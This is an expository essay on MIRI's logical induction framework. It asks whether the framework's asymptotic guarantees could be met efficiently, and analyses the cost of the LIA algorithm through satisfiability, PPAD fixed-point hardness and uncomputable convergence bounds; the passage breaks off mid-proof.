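# Logical Induction as an Existence Proof: Can Its Asymptotic Guarantees Be Met by Efficient Algorithms?

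## The question and the background it needs

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising those probabilities as proofs arrive. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) stated a condition that good probabilities should meet, constructed an algorithm, called LIA, that provably meets it, and derived many attractive properties from the condition. LIA's guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they hold eventually or in the limit, with no stated time by which they must. LIA is also far too slow to use.

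In 2017 the blogger nostalgebraist published an essay against the paper, and Tarn Fletcher posted a link to it on a forum for AI alignment researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working in that field, replied that most of the essay amounted to one complaint, that the results are only asymptotic, and that the same is true of half of theoretical computer science. She wrote that LIA is obviously impractical and that nobody meant it to be practical. She took it as an existence proof that certain asymptotic standards for reasoning can be satisfied. She added that logical induction should have efficient analogues for some large natural class of problems, although nobody knows them yet. Her critics in the thread accepted the theorems but not the step from "possible in the limit" to "possible efficiently".

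### Uncertainty about what follows

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduced the subject to mathematicians with the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Nobody can compute that digit in a reasonable time, and most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%. Yet the digit isn't random, because the definition of pi determines it. The 10% doesn't rest on a theorem either, since mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi.

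Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss they didn't see, and only an observation will help with that. Or they may know the input too but not have had time to work out the output, in which case they can resolve the uncertainty just by thinking.

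Standard probability theory does not allow for the second case. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit is a 7", since a true mathematical statement follows from anything, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950. Yuan gives a general version, in which a probability assignment that obeys all the rules, conditional on some axioms, is the same as a probability distribution over the mathematical structures in which those axioms hold. Every theorem is true in all of those structures, so every theorem gets probability 1 from the start, however long its proof.

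Relaxing the rule until someone has proved the implication is an old idea, but it doesn't specify what the probabilities should be in the meantime. The 2016 paper addresses that question.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

The framework has two parts, a deductive process and a reasoner. The deductive process is a computable procedure that releases a growing list of proven sentences day by day, where a "day" is one step of the procedure. In the standard example, it releases on day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner assigns every sentence a number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues picture these numbers in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of the language and a new column every day.

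"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 10% means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 10 cents. The market is the sequence of price lists, one per day.

A trader is a strategy for betting against those prices. For each day, it specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. Buying one share of a sentence φ at price p changes the trader's worth by 1 − p if φ is true and by −p if it is false. A trader can make money without using any information about what φ means or whether it is true. For example, if φ costs less than "not not φ", a trader can profit by buying φ and selling "not not φ".

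The function has to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. Without this requirement, a strategy could buy a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" when it is priced below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, leaving no stable price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

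A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The possible values on a given day are the values the holdings would have under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with what the deductive process has released so far. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day t, the trader could in principle lose everything it has paid until then, which is at most t/2 dollars. From day t on, every consistent assignment makes each share worth $1, so the holdings gain 50 cents a day forever.

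The definition also covers bets that never pay out. Let φ and ψ be two sentences, neither provable, whose disjunction "φ or ψ" is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together, and once the disjunction is proved, every consistent assignment of truth values makes the bundle worth at least $10. A market that kept offering those prices could be exploited, even though neither φ nor ψ would ever be proved.

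A logical inductor is any market that satisfies the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. "Efficiently computable" means that a program can produce the trader's strategy for day n in polynomial time, or at most some fixed power of n steps. The usual contrast is with exponential time, which grows much faster. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Without some limit on traders the criterion would be too strict, because an unlimited trader could compute the answers and bet on them. The exact limit matters less. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient, and they note that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

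In the definition of a logical inductor, "efficient" describes the traders and not the reasoner who has to withstand all of them, so it doesn't indicate how much computation the reasoner needs. LIA combines every efficient trader into one and then searches for prices at which that trader makes almost no profit. As Oscar Cunningham pointed out in a comment under Yuan's article, the combined trader is computable but not efficiently computable.

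### The digits of pi as a test

The late digits of pi illustrate how a property follows from the criterion and how little it reveals about time. For each n, let φₙ be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) already has too many digits to write out. But φₙ stays short, so a program can write it down quickly even though nobody could check whether it is true.

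Assume that these digits are hard to predict, meaning that any efficient rule for picking out an infinite subset of the φₙ, including rules that use the market's prices, picks out a subset in which one sentence in ten is true. Suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 8 cents for infinitely many n. A trader can buy on just those days, limiting its possible losses by never holding more than one share's worth of undecided sentences. By the assumption, a tenth of its shares pay out in the long run, so it earns at least 2 cents a share on average, and it never runs out of opportunities. That trader exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion. The same argument works for overpricing, and for any gap in place of 2 cents, so the price of φₙ on day n must converge to 10 cents as n grows.

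Garrabrant and colleagues have a matching result for theorems. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of true and provable sentences, the price of the nth one on day n converges to 1, no matter how long the proofs are. They illustrate this with Ramanujan handing conjectures to Hardy, who, after enough of them have checked out, starts to believe new ones as they arrive, long before he can verify them. A logical inductor "outpaces" deduction in this sense, which is stronger than agreeing with the proofs in the limit. A program that gives every sentence probability 0 and changes it to 1 when a proof turns up would eventually get all the theorems right, but it would never learn to predict a theorem before its proof appeared.

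Both results guarantee convergence without limiting how long it takes. The claim about pi means that for every margin ε there is some day N after which the price of φₙ on day n stays within ε of 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning in a "timely manner", but they note directly after the definition that nothing restricts how large N may be. "Timely" refers to matching the nth sentence with the nth day, not to how many days go by before the prices become accurate. A market could price every one of these sentences at 90 cents for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor, since changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies the criterion.

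### What the authors said it was for

In the introduction to "Logical Induction", Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm, LIA, uses its resources inefficiently and that its properties hold only asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", or in the limit. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also collected seventeen desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty from the earlier literature. The fourteenth is that the algorithm should run efficiently and be usable in practice. They report that LIA meets the first twelve but fails the fourteenth. They acknowledge that readers may disagree about how well LIA achieves even the first twelve when it meets a standard only in the limit or with errors that vanish slowly.

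The closing discussion of "Logical Induction" rightly compares logical inductors to Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable 1964 scheme for predicting any computable sequence of observations. Belief propagation, a fast approximate method that people use on real probability models, is a less apt comparison. According to the paper, logical inductors would probably be useful first as models, replacing the logically omniscient agents of game theory and economics, and as a theoretical reference point for designers of practical approximations.

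Ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models and reward the accurate ones, work well in machine learning, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard them as practical relatives of Solomonoff's scheme. By analogy, they thought it plausible that approaches inspired by logical induction could handle logical uncertainty well in practice. They sketched an experiment that would pick a narrow domain, take a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time, and use something like gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They wrote that whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns was an empirical question that "remains to be tested". Less cautiously, they also wrote in the same discussion that LIA shows the criterion "can be met in practice by computable reasoners", where "in practice" can only mean that a program exists.

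Nate Soares, one of the paper's five authors, makes the same comparison a little more boldly in *New paper*, his 12 September 2016 announcement on MIRI's website. He calls LIA "theoretical rather than practical" and a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory. A footnote claims that Solomonoff induction "gave rise to" ensemble methods, and that its differences from LIA point towards new ones for logical uncertainty. In places, the paper makes a weaker historical claim, that Solomonoff's basic idiom is "commonplace" in statistics and machine learning, which could be true even if those fields didn't get it from him. The difference matters because an argument from precedent needs the ideal theory to have helped people find the practical method.

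Andrew Critch, another of the five, presented the work in a talk whose slides carry the same credit as the paper, to Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues under the title *Logical Induction*. One slide lists things that are "more feasible than one might think". Among them is avoiding exploitation under a fairly arbitrary set of conditions, and another is outpacing deduction "in principle". It would be easy to read "feasible" as a forecast about software. A table elsewhere in the slides rules that out. It has a column headed "Feasibility", and the entry for ordinary probability theory in that column is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run at all. LIA stands in the row below, as the entry for logical uncertainty. To be feasible in Critch's sense, a standard of reasoning needs some mathematical object that attains it. (Efficiency appears in the slides too, among the past desiderata,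 as running in polynomial and "preferably" quadratic time.)

### Three claims under one name

"Existence proof" can thus carry at least three different claims about logical induction:

1. The desiderata are consistent with one another.
2. A computable algorithm meets them.
3. An efficient algorithm that meets something like them, for a large natural class of problems, probably exists.

In 2016 there was real reason to doubt that the standards were consistent. The full list of seventeen is inconsistent. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown in 2013 that no computable procedure can combine a weak form of coherence in the limit, the avoidance of unfounded certainty, and a rule that one should become certain of a universal statement as one sees all of its instances confirmed. LIA therefore does not satisfy the last of these. By MIRI's account, the work began with a puzzle about two of the standards.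 The team had simple algorithms for recognising patterns in what is provable, and simple algorithms for recognising statistical patterns like the one in the digits of pi, but the two kinds seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found logical induction by trying to get both at once, and it shows that the two standards are compatible.

Computability is a further requirement, which other proposals had failed to meet. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive probability distribution over logical sentences, but Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate it. LIA meets the requirement because it is a program. These first two claims are settled, and nostalgebraist said in the thread that the theorems follow from their premises.

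No theorem in the paper implies the efficiency claim, and "large natural class" has no agreed definition. An efficient analogue would vindicate the claim. This would be an algorithm with a practical running time and a similar guarantee, for a narrower class of problems or against a narrower class of rival strategies. It needn't be a faster LIA. Garrabrant explained in a later online discussion that the paper puts the criterion ahead of any particular algorithm partly to encourage generalisation, since the same idea can be applied to other collections of hypotheses, and to sequences of bits instead of sentences of logic. This gives researchers more settings in which they might find an analogue, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, because the failure of one candidate is little evidence against the rest.

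Kosoy based it on two comparisons, one to Solomonoff induction again and the other to empirical risk minimisation, the rule of choosing whichever hypothesis makes the fewest errors on the data seen so far. Following that rule exactly is computationally intractable for neural networks, yet gradient descent, a substitute that needs less computation, works well for reasons that she said nobody understood. She was more interested in forecasting than in formal logic, and had written a paper that extends the betting construction to forecasting.

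Alex Mennen, another participant, thought the comparisons were too favorable to logical induction. He thought an asymptotic result is encouraging only if results of that type usually come with good finite ones, and he doubted that this one does. Another commenter, who used logical induction in research, thought the guarantees were about as strong as anyone could ask for, but that any practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like a logical inductor.

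Nostalgebraist explained that the essay's main objection was that the standards are too weak, and that whether anyone can meet them in practice was a separate question. Kosoy had first answered a different objection. If nostalgebraist is right, a fast algorithm with the same kind of guarantee could still be of little use, because a guarantee with no time limit allows prices to be useless for as long as anyone uses them. A useful efficient analogue would need a short running time per day and also a bound on the number of days before its prices become useful, or on the number of mistakes it makes along the way.

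## The logical induction algorithm and where its cost comes from

LIA produces one finite list of prices each day. Garrabrant and colleagues build the algorithm from three subroutines. TradingFirm merges many traders into one, Budgeter limits how much each of them can lose, and MarketMaker sets prices at which the merged trader makes almost no profit. The subroutines are short to write down, but running them takes a lot of computation because of what they have to search through.

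### TradingFirm: every efficient trader on one list

The logical induction criterion covers all efficiently computable traders, so LIA needs a list that contains them all. No program can always tell which other programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard method of listing pairs, each with a program M and a polynomial f. On day n, the pair's trader follows the trading strategy that M outputs on input n within f(n) steps. If M takes longer, or outputs something that isn't a trading strategy, the trader does nothing that day. The time limit makes every trader on the list efficient, and the list includes every efficient trader because each one's program is paired somewhere with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

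TradingFirm starts the kth of these traders on day k, so only n traders are active on day n and the day's work is finite.

If TradingFirm simply added up the traders' orders, one trader's losses could cancel out another's profits. For example, if one trader earns a dollar a day and another loses two, their sum loses money, so a market could withstand the sum while the first trader exploits it. TradingFirm therefore includes one copy of every trader for each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, ... dollars, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). Before weighting, that copy can lose at most b dollars, so the most that all the copies together can ever lose is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

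Only finitely many of the infinitely many budgets make a difference on a given day. A program can use the formulas of a trader's strategies to calculate an upper limit on what the trader could have lost by day n, whatever the prices were. A budget above that limit does not constrain the trader up to that day, so TradingFirm treats all the copies with larger budgets as one.

### Budgeter: no copy can lose more than its budget

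Budgeter checks all the assignments of true and false, called worlds, that are consistent with the proofs released so far. For each world, it computes how much money the copy has left, which is b plus the value of its past trades, and how much today's order would lose. If the loss exceeds the money left in any world, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until the copy can cover the loss in every world.

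For example, suppose a copy with a budget of $2 and no past trades orders five shares of φ at 80 cents. The order would lose $4 if φ is false, so Budgeter halves it to two and a half shares. Budgeter also stops a copy with budget b if the trader's unscaled trades have already reached a loss of b in some world that was consistent at the time. The stop is permanent even if a proof rules out that world the next day, but copies with larger budgets keep trading.

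Budgeter considers only consistent worlds, which keeps it from restricting riskless trades. Suppose φ and "not φ" both cost 40 cents. A trader that buys one share of each pays 80 cents for shares that are together worth $1 in every consistent world, so Budgeter lets it repeat the trade at any scale. If Budgeter also counted worlds in which φ and "not φ" are both false, the 80 cents would seem at risk, and the copy of the trader with a $1 budget would have to stop after two days of riskless profit.

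Budgeter is also the only one of the three subroutines that uses the proofs. Once the deductive process releases φ, every consistent world makes φ true, so buying φ below $1 can't lose money. Budgeter then doesn't limit those purchases, while the copies that keep selling φ lose money until they use up their budgets. After that, the buyers' orders push the price of φ towards $1.

Budgeter outputs a formula rather than a number because a trader's order depends on the day's prices, which LIA has not set yet. The scaling factor also depends continuously on those prices.

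### MarketMaker: prices that leave nothing to win

MarketMaker takes the merged trader's formula for day n and searches for prices at which the resulting order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, including inconsistent ones. This is more than the criterion requires.

To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a map from price lists to price lists. For each sentence, the map takes the current price, adds the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices or subtracts the number it would sell, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it works for the proof. With k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and the map sends this cube into itself. The map is continuous because trading strategies must be. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous map of a cube into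 itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

Suppose the trader buys shares of φ at this fixed point. Adding a positive number to the price of φ has not changed it, so the price must already be at the upper limit of $1. If the trader sells φ, the price must be $0 for the same reason. Nobody can profit in any world by buying at $1 or selling at $0, and the trader doesn't trade φ at any price in between.

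The fixed point may have irrational coordinates, but LIA outputs only rational prices. Because the trader's gain changes continuously with the prices, every price list close enough to the fixed point keeps the gain below 2^(−n), and some of these lists are rational. MarketMaker goes through the rational price lists one by one and takes the first that keeps the gain below 2^(−n). Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this search ends. Sentences that are not part of the day's order get the price 0.

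An example with a single sentence φ and two traders shows what the fixed point looks like. At price p, each trader buys 2(v − p) shares, where v is a fixed number and a negative result means a sale. The trader that comes first in the list has v = 0.7 and the next one has v = 0.3. As long as no budget constrains them, the copies of the first trader have a total weight of 1/2 and those of the other a total weight of 1/4. The merged order is then

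1/2 × 2(0.7 − p) + 1/4 × 2(0.3 − p) = 0.85 − 1.5p,

which is zero at p = 0.567. This is the average of 0.7 and 0.3, weighted 2 to 1. At that price the 0.7 trader buys 0.267 shares and the 0.3 trader sells 0.533, and after weighting the two orders cancel.

MarketMaker accepts any price close enough to 56.7 cents, and how close it must be depends on the day. With this merged order, any price from about 52.3 to 60.1 cents passes on day 5, but on day 10 the range is only 56.52 to 56.78 cents. From day 9 on, no price in whole cents is close enough.

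Budgets eventually affect the price in the example. If φ stays undecided, the 0.3 trader risks about 23 cents a day and the 0.7 trader about 15. The 0.3 trader's copy with a $1 budget is the first to stop, so the 0.3 trader loses half its weight. The price then rises to 62 cents, even though neither φ nor its negation has been proved. A trader's influence in LIA depends on how much it could still lose, so on an undecided question the trader that stakes less money keeps its influence longer.

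### Why no efficient trader exploits LIA

Each day, LIA runs TradingFirm on the earlier price lists and gives the resulting formula to MarketMaker, which sets LIA's prices for that day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a recursion in which the two subroutines compete "and MarketMaker wins". The proof is by contradiction.

Suppose some efficient trader exploits LIA, and let k be its position on TradingFirm's list. Omitting its trades before day k changes its worth by at most a fixed amount, so the shortened version still exploits LIA. By the definition of exploitation, its possible losses are bounded, so some whole-dollar budget b exceeds all of them. Budgeter never shrinks the copy with budget b, so that copy also exploits LIA.

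TradingFirm includes the copy with weight 2^(−k−b), and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. In every consistent world, on every day, it follows that

TradingFirm's holdings ≥ 2^(−k−b) × the copy's holdings − 2.

The copy's holdings have no upper limit, so TradingFirm's have none either. But MarketMaker has limited TradingFirm's gain to 2^(−n) on each day n, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. TradingFirm can't win more than a dollar in total, which is a contradiction. (The inequality also puts a limit on what any one trader can win from LIA, a limit that doubles with each place further down the list.)

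This argument depends very little on the exact numbers, as long as the weights keep the total possible loss finite and the daily tolerances have a finite sum. Some of LIA's cost comes from choices made to keep the proof tidy, and a programmer could change those without losing the guarantee.

### What one day can cost

If the merged order on some day covers 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents, there are 101 possible prices for each sentence and 101^20, or about 10^40, candidate price lists. MarketMaker must test each list in 2^20, or about a million, worlds, one for each combination of true and false across the 20 sentences, for a total of about 10^46 tests. A computer doing a billion billion tests per second would need 4 × 10^20 years, or roughly thirty billion times the age of the universe.

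Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the tolerance halves every day. If the price spacing has to halve too, each additional day multiplies the number of candidates by 2^20, or about a million, even if the number of sentences stays at 20.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker lists the fractions. But the running time has three sources, and a better method could shorten some more than others.

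### The list of traders

Running the traders' programs is not what makes the list computationally demanding. Any list will do as long as each efficient trader appears at least once, so a programmer could pad it with traders that never trade. With enough padding, TradingFirm has almost nothing to run on any given day, but every useful trader arrives later.

Even without padding, a trader may wait a very long time to start. The number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit, so if the list is ordered by length, a trader whose program and clock take 100 bits to write down may have about 10^30 others ahead of it. It would then start about 10^30 days late, with a weight of 2^(−10^30). TradingFirm could admit traders faster, for instance 2^n of them on day n. That would cut the wait to about 100 days, but LIA would have to run about 10^30 programs on day 100.

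The extreme weights are easier to fix. The proof only requires the total loss to be finite, so the weights could shrink like 1/k² instead of 2^(−k). The trader in the example would then have a weight of about 10^(−60), which is still tiny but far less extreme.

The budgets also add avoidable computation. TradingFirm runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget up to the limit on that trader's possible losses. A short formula can order an enormous number of shares, and a trader that orders 2^100 shares could require about 2^100 copies. Budgets of $2, $4, $8 and so on would work as well, with weights that shrink faster than the budgets grow, because one of them exceeds any given bound. About a hundred copies would then be enough.

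No such repair works for the wait, because it comes from knowing nothing in advance about which traders are useful. Someone who does know can put those traders first or drop the rest. With a list of a few hundred well-chosen traders, this part of LIA would take little compute, but the guarantee would hold only against those traders.

A theorem in *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* suggests that a more powerful class of traders doesn't always give a better market. If a market withstands all polynomial-time traders, then its prices on a sparse series of days, spaced further and further apart, withstand all exponential-time traders, provided that one also reads the deductive process only on those days. A long enough wait can thus make up for weaker traders. The theorem doesn't make LIA faster, because each day's prices depend on all the earlier ones,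 so LIA can't skip the days in between.

### The check over consistent worlds

In the example with 20 sentences, MarketMaker can replace its tests of each candidate in about a million worlds with 20 comparisons and get the same result. Its test covers every combination of true and false, so it can find the worst world by taking the sentences separately. This is the world where the trader gains most, because every sentence the order buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. Adding up the gains on the 20 sentences in that world gives the largest possible gain.

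The shortcut fails for Budgeter, which must exclude inconsistent worlds. If a trader holds both φ and "not φ", Budgeter can't treat them separately, because exactly one of them pays out. It has to check whether the trader would lose more than its budget in any consistent world.

That question is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true. To see why, let F be a formula built from undecided sentences about which the deductive process has released nothing, and suppose a trader buys one share of "not F" for 50 cents. The trader loses the 50 cents in exactly the worlds where F is true, so Budgeter finds a possible loss if and only if some assignment satisfies F. An exact and fast Budgeter would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

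Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, the first problem shown to be so. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if every problem in NP also reduces to it. A polynomial-time method for satisfiability would therefore prove that P = NP, which almost nobody expects. Unless P = NP, no implementation of Budgeter can be both exact and fast on every input.

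This describes the worst case. Modern satisfiability solvers routinely handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables by exploiting the structure of those problems. A Budgeter built on such a solver might efficiently handle many of the orders real traders would produce. It certainly doesn't need to go through all the worlds one by one, as the construction does.

Budgeter's check uses only the rules for logical connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", and it treats a statement about all numbers as a single unit without looking inside. A program can always complete this check in a finite time. If Budgeter had to check whether a world is consistent with the whole of arithmetic, LIA would not be computable, because no program can decide that in general.

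The rules could be relaxed further by having Budgeter ignore consistency altogether. It could then handle each sentence separately, as MarketMaker does, and no copy would ever exceed its budget. But this would also stop the copies that profit from riskless trades in φ and "not φ", and much of a logical inductor's coherence depends on those trades. Budgeter could instead use a partial check that runs in polynomial time and rules out some of the inconsistent worlds. This would protect the budgets just as well and let a trader profit from the logical relations that the check detects. The criterion would be weaker and the algorithm faster, though MarketMaker would still have to find the prices.

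### The search for a fixed point

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show where it is. In 1989, Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that any algorithm that searches for a fixed point only by evaluating the map at points of its choice needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their proof doesn't rely on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. MarketMaker's brute-force search is an algorithm of this kind, since it tries out prices and looks at the resulting order, and the number of dimensions is the number of sentences in the order.

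MarketMaker, however, also has the trader's formula and could in principle analyse it. The known results for that case involve PPAD, a class of problems that Papadimitriou defined in 1994. The basic PPAD problem concerns a network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. Given a junction where a route starts, the task is to find an end of some route. Following the streets from the start always reaches one, but a short program can describe a network so large that the route has exponentially many junctions. Finding an approximate fixed point of a map given by a formula or a circuit is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. So is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

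Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The evidence that these problems are hard is weaker than it is for NP-complete problems. A PPAD problem always has a solution, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard. If P equals NP, every PPAD problem can also be solved in polynomial time.

These results apply to MarketMaker because its task is as general as Brouwer's theorem. For any continuous map g from the cube of price lists to itself, there is a trader that buys g(p) − p shares of each sentence when the price list is p. Suppose MarketMaker returns a price list p at which this trader gains at most ε in any world. If g(p) is higher than p by d for some sentence, the trader buys d shares of it at a price of at most 1 − d, because g(p) can't be above 1. It gains at least d² on that sentence if the sentence is true, and there are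 truth values for the other sentences at which it loses nothing on them, so d² is at most ε. The same reasoning works when g(p) is lower than p, so p is within √ε of g(p) for every sentence. A fast MarketMaker for arbitrary traders would therefore be a fast way to find approximate Brouwer fixed points in general.

In LIA, MarketMaker receives one particular mixture of traders each day, which could be easier to handle than the worst case. Relying on that would be odd, though, because the mixture eventually includes every efficient trader.

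Relaxing the tolerance helps a little. The proof would also work with a daily tolerance of 1/n² instead of 2^(−n), because the sum of 1/n² over all days is also finite. On day 100 the tolerance would be one ten-thousandth of a dollar instead of 10^(−30), so MarketMaker could use a much coarser grid. But the number of candidates would still be exponential in the number of sentences, and the fixed-point problem remains PPAD-complete at this kind of precision if the number of sentences grows.

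Restricting the traders helps much more. If every trader's order for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price and falls as the price rises, then pricing 20 sentences is 20 separate one-sentence problems, and MarketMaker can solve each by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. MarketMaker can also handle some interaction between sentences, such as when the orders are the slopes of a single concave (dome-shaped) function of the prices. The prices it needs are then the ones that maximize this function, and standard methods such as gradient ascent find them quickly. For example, a trader's orders have this form if it buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the more expensive one, in proportion to the difference in price.

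Many other useful traders fall outside the dome-shaped case. For example, a trader might buy ψ whenever the price of φ is high and trade in nothing else. Its orders are not the slopes of any function, because the price of φ affects its order for ψ but the price of ψ doesn't affect its order for φ. Budgeter creates a similar problem because it multiplies a trader's whole order by a factor that can depend on many prices at once. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment with simple traders and something like gradient descent. Theory would support this approach in the dome-shaped cases, but it might not work in the others.

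A more drastic change would be to hide the current day's prices from the traders. Their orders would then be fixed numbers, and MarketMaker could set prices without any search, charging $1 for whatever the merged trader buys and paying nothing for whatever it sells. But the prices would jump between 0 and 1 with the latest order, so there would be no reason to believe them. The prices in LIA carry information because a trader can decline to buy when the price is too high, and this dependence of orders on prices creates the fixed-point problem.

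A Python implementation of LIA contains all three subroutines, including the brute-force search, but leaves out the list of all possible traders. The user supplies the next trader at each step, because enumerating programs would make even a simple test impractical. The demonstration uses three sentences about whether Socrates is mortal.

We can infer less from the hardness results about other logical inductors. LIA limits the merged trader to a tiny gain each day in every world, but the criterion only forbids unlimited gains over all time in consistent worlds. A different algorithm could lose to traders for a while and recover later, and the criterion doesn't require it to solve a fixed-point problem each day.

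## What no logical inductor can do quickly

Two limits follow from the logical induction criterion itself, so they apply to every logical inductor, including any that someone might build to use much less computation than LIA. No program can calculate how long to wait until the price of a provable sentence stays near $1, and no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time.

### The waiting time is uncomputable

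Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute a bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in provable sentences. Such a bound would be a function f that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day. If φ is provable, its price must stay above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). If φ is not provable, f may return any day, but it must return one, since nobody can tell in general which sentences are provable. The result holds for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic.

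Suppose there were a program for f. Let φ be the sentence "program M halts". We run two processes in parallel. The first runs M. The second, a price search, checks all pairs of a day n and a whole number b for a case where n is later than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is still at most 1 − 1/b.

If M halts, the steps of its run give a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic. The price of φ then obeys f, so the run ends and the price search never does. If M doesn't halt, φ has no proof in Peano arithmetic, assuming that everything Peano arithmetic proves about programs is true. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence can't converge to $1, so the price of φ eventually stays below 1 − 1/b for some b, and the search finds a case where the price doesn't obey f. Exactly one of the run and the search always ends, so we could tell whether M halts by seeing which one does. But Alan Turing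 proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every M.

The proof relies on the fact that the price of an unprovable sentence φ never converges to $1. A trader can sell one share of φ when the price exceeds 50 cents, another when it exceeds 75 cents, another at 87.5 cents, and so on. (A continuous version of this strategy works too.) It can lose at most 50 cents on the first share, 25 on the next, and so on, or a dollar in total. If φ is unprovable, it is false in some consistent worlds, where the trader gains at least 50 cents on every share. If the price converged to $1, the trader would sell infinitely many shares and exploit the market.

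Asking for less precision doesn't help. Suppose a program could return, for each sentence, a deadline after which the price stays above 90 cents if the sentence is provable. The prices of φ and "not φ" add up to $1 in the limit, so at least one converges to 50 cents or less. For any φ, one could therefore wait until one of the two prices is at or below 90 cents after its deadline and conclude that that sentence is unprovable. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which no program can do for Peano arithmetic. Alex Mennen gave a short argument of this kind in the 2017 thread.

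Plain proof search has the same limitation. No program can compute an upper bound on the wait for a proof, since one could then search up to that bound and know whether a proof exists. People still find automated theorem provers useful, so an uncomputable waiting time doesn't by itself make a method useless. A market can avoid the wait by pricing every sentence at $1 from the start, but then it prices false sentences at $1 too.

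Sentences like "M halts" are also unusually demanding because they put no limit on how long M may run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors do better when the running time is bounded. If M never halts, the price on day n of "M halts within 2ⁿ steps" converges to 0, as it does with any computable function in place of 2ⁿ. This holds even if Peano arithmetic can't prove that M runs forever, although the price of "M halts" then converges to a positive value.

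### No logical inductor runs in polynomial time

The criterion also rules out a logical inductor that runs in polynomial time each day, even if its prices take a long time to become accurate. One way to derive this combines provability induction with the time hierarchy theorem. Provability induction, the result about Ramanujan's conjectures, has a counterpart for refutable sentences, in which the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 0. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, roughly guarantees that programs can solve more problems if they have more time.

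Suppose that some market can compute the price of any short sentence on day n in n^c steps, for a fixed number c, including the steps to run the deductive process. The proof of the hierarchy theorem provides a program M whose output no program this fast can always match. M works from a list of programs in which every program appears infinitely often. Given a string of n ones, M runs the nth program on the list on the same string for n^(c+1) steps. If that program rejects the string, M accepts it, and otherwise M rejects it. For large n, this takes M fewer than n^(c+2) steps. Any program that needs only about n^c steps finishes within M's time limit for large n, so from then on M gives the opposite answer every time that program comes up on the list.

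Now let αₙ be the sentence "M accepts the string of n ones". M always halts, so Peano arithmetic can prove or refute each αₙ. Provability induction doesn't apply to the αₙ directly, because it covers only sequences in which every sentence is provable or every sentence is refutable. But a program can run M first and use the outcome to write down two sequences that qualify:

- αₙ if M accepts, and "0 = 0" if M rejects. Every sentence in this sequence is provable.
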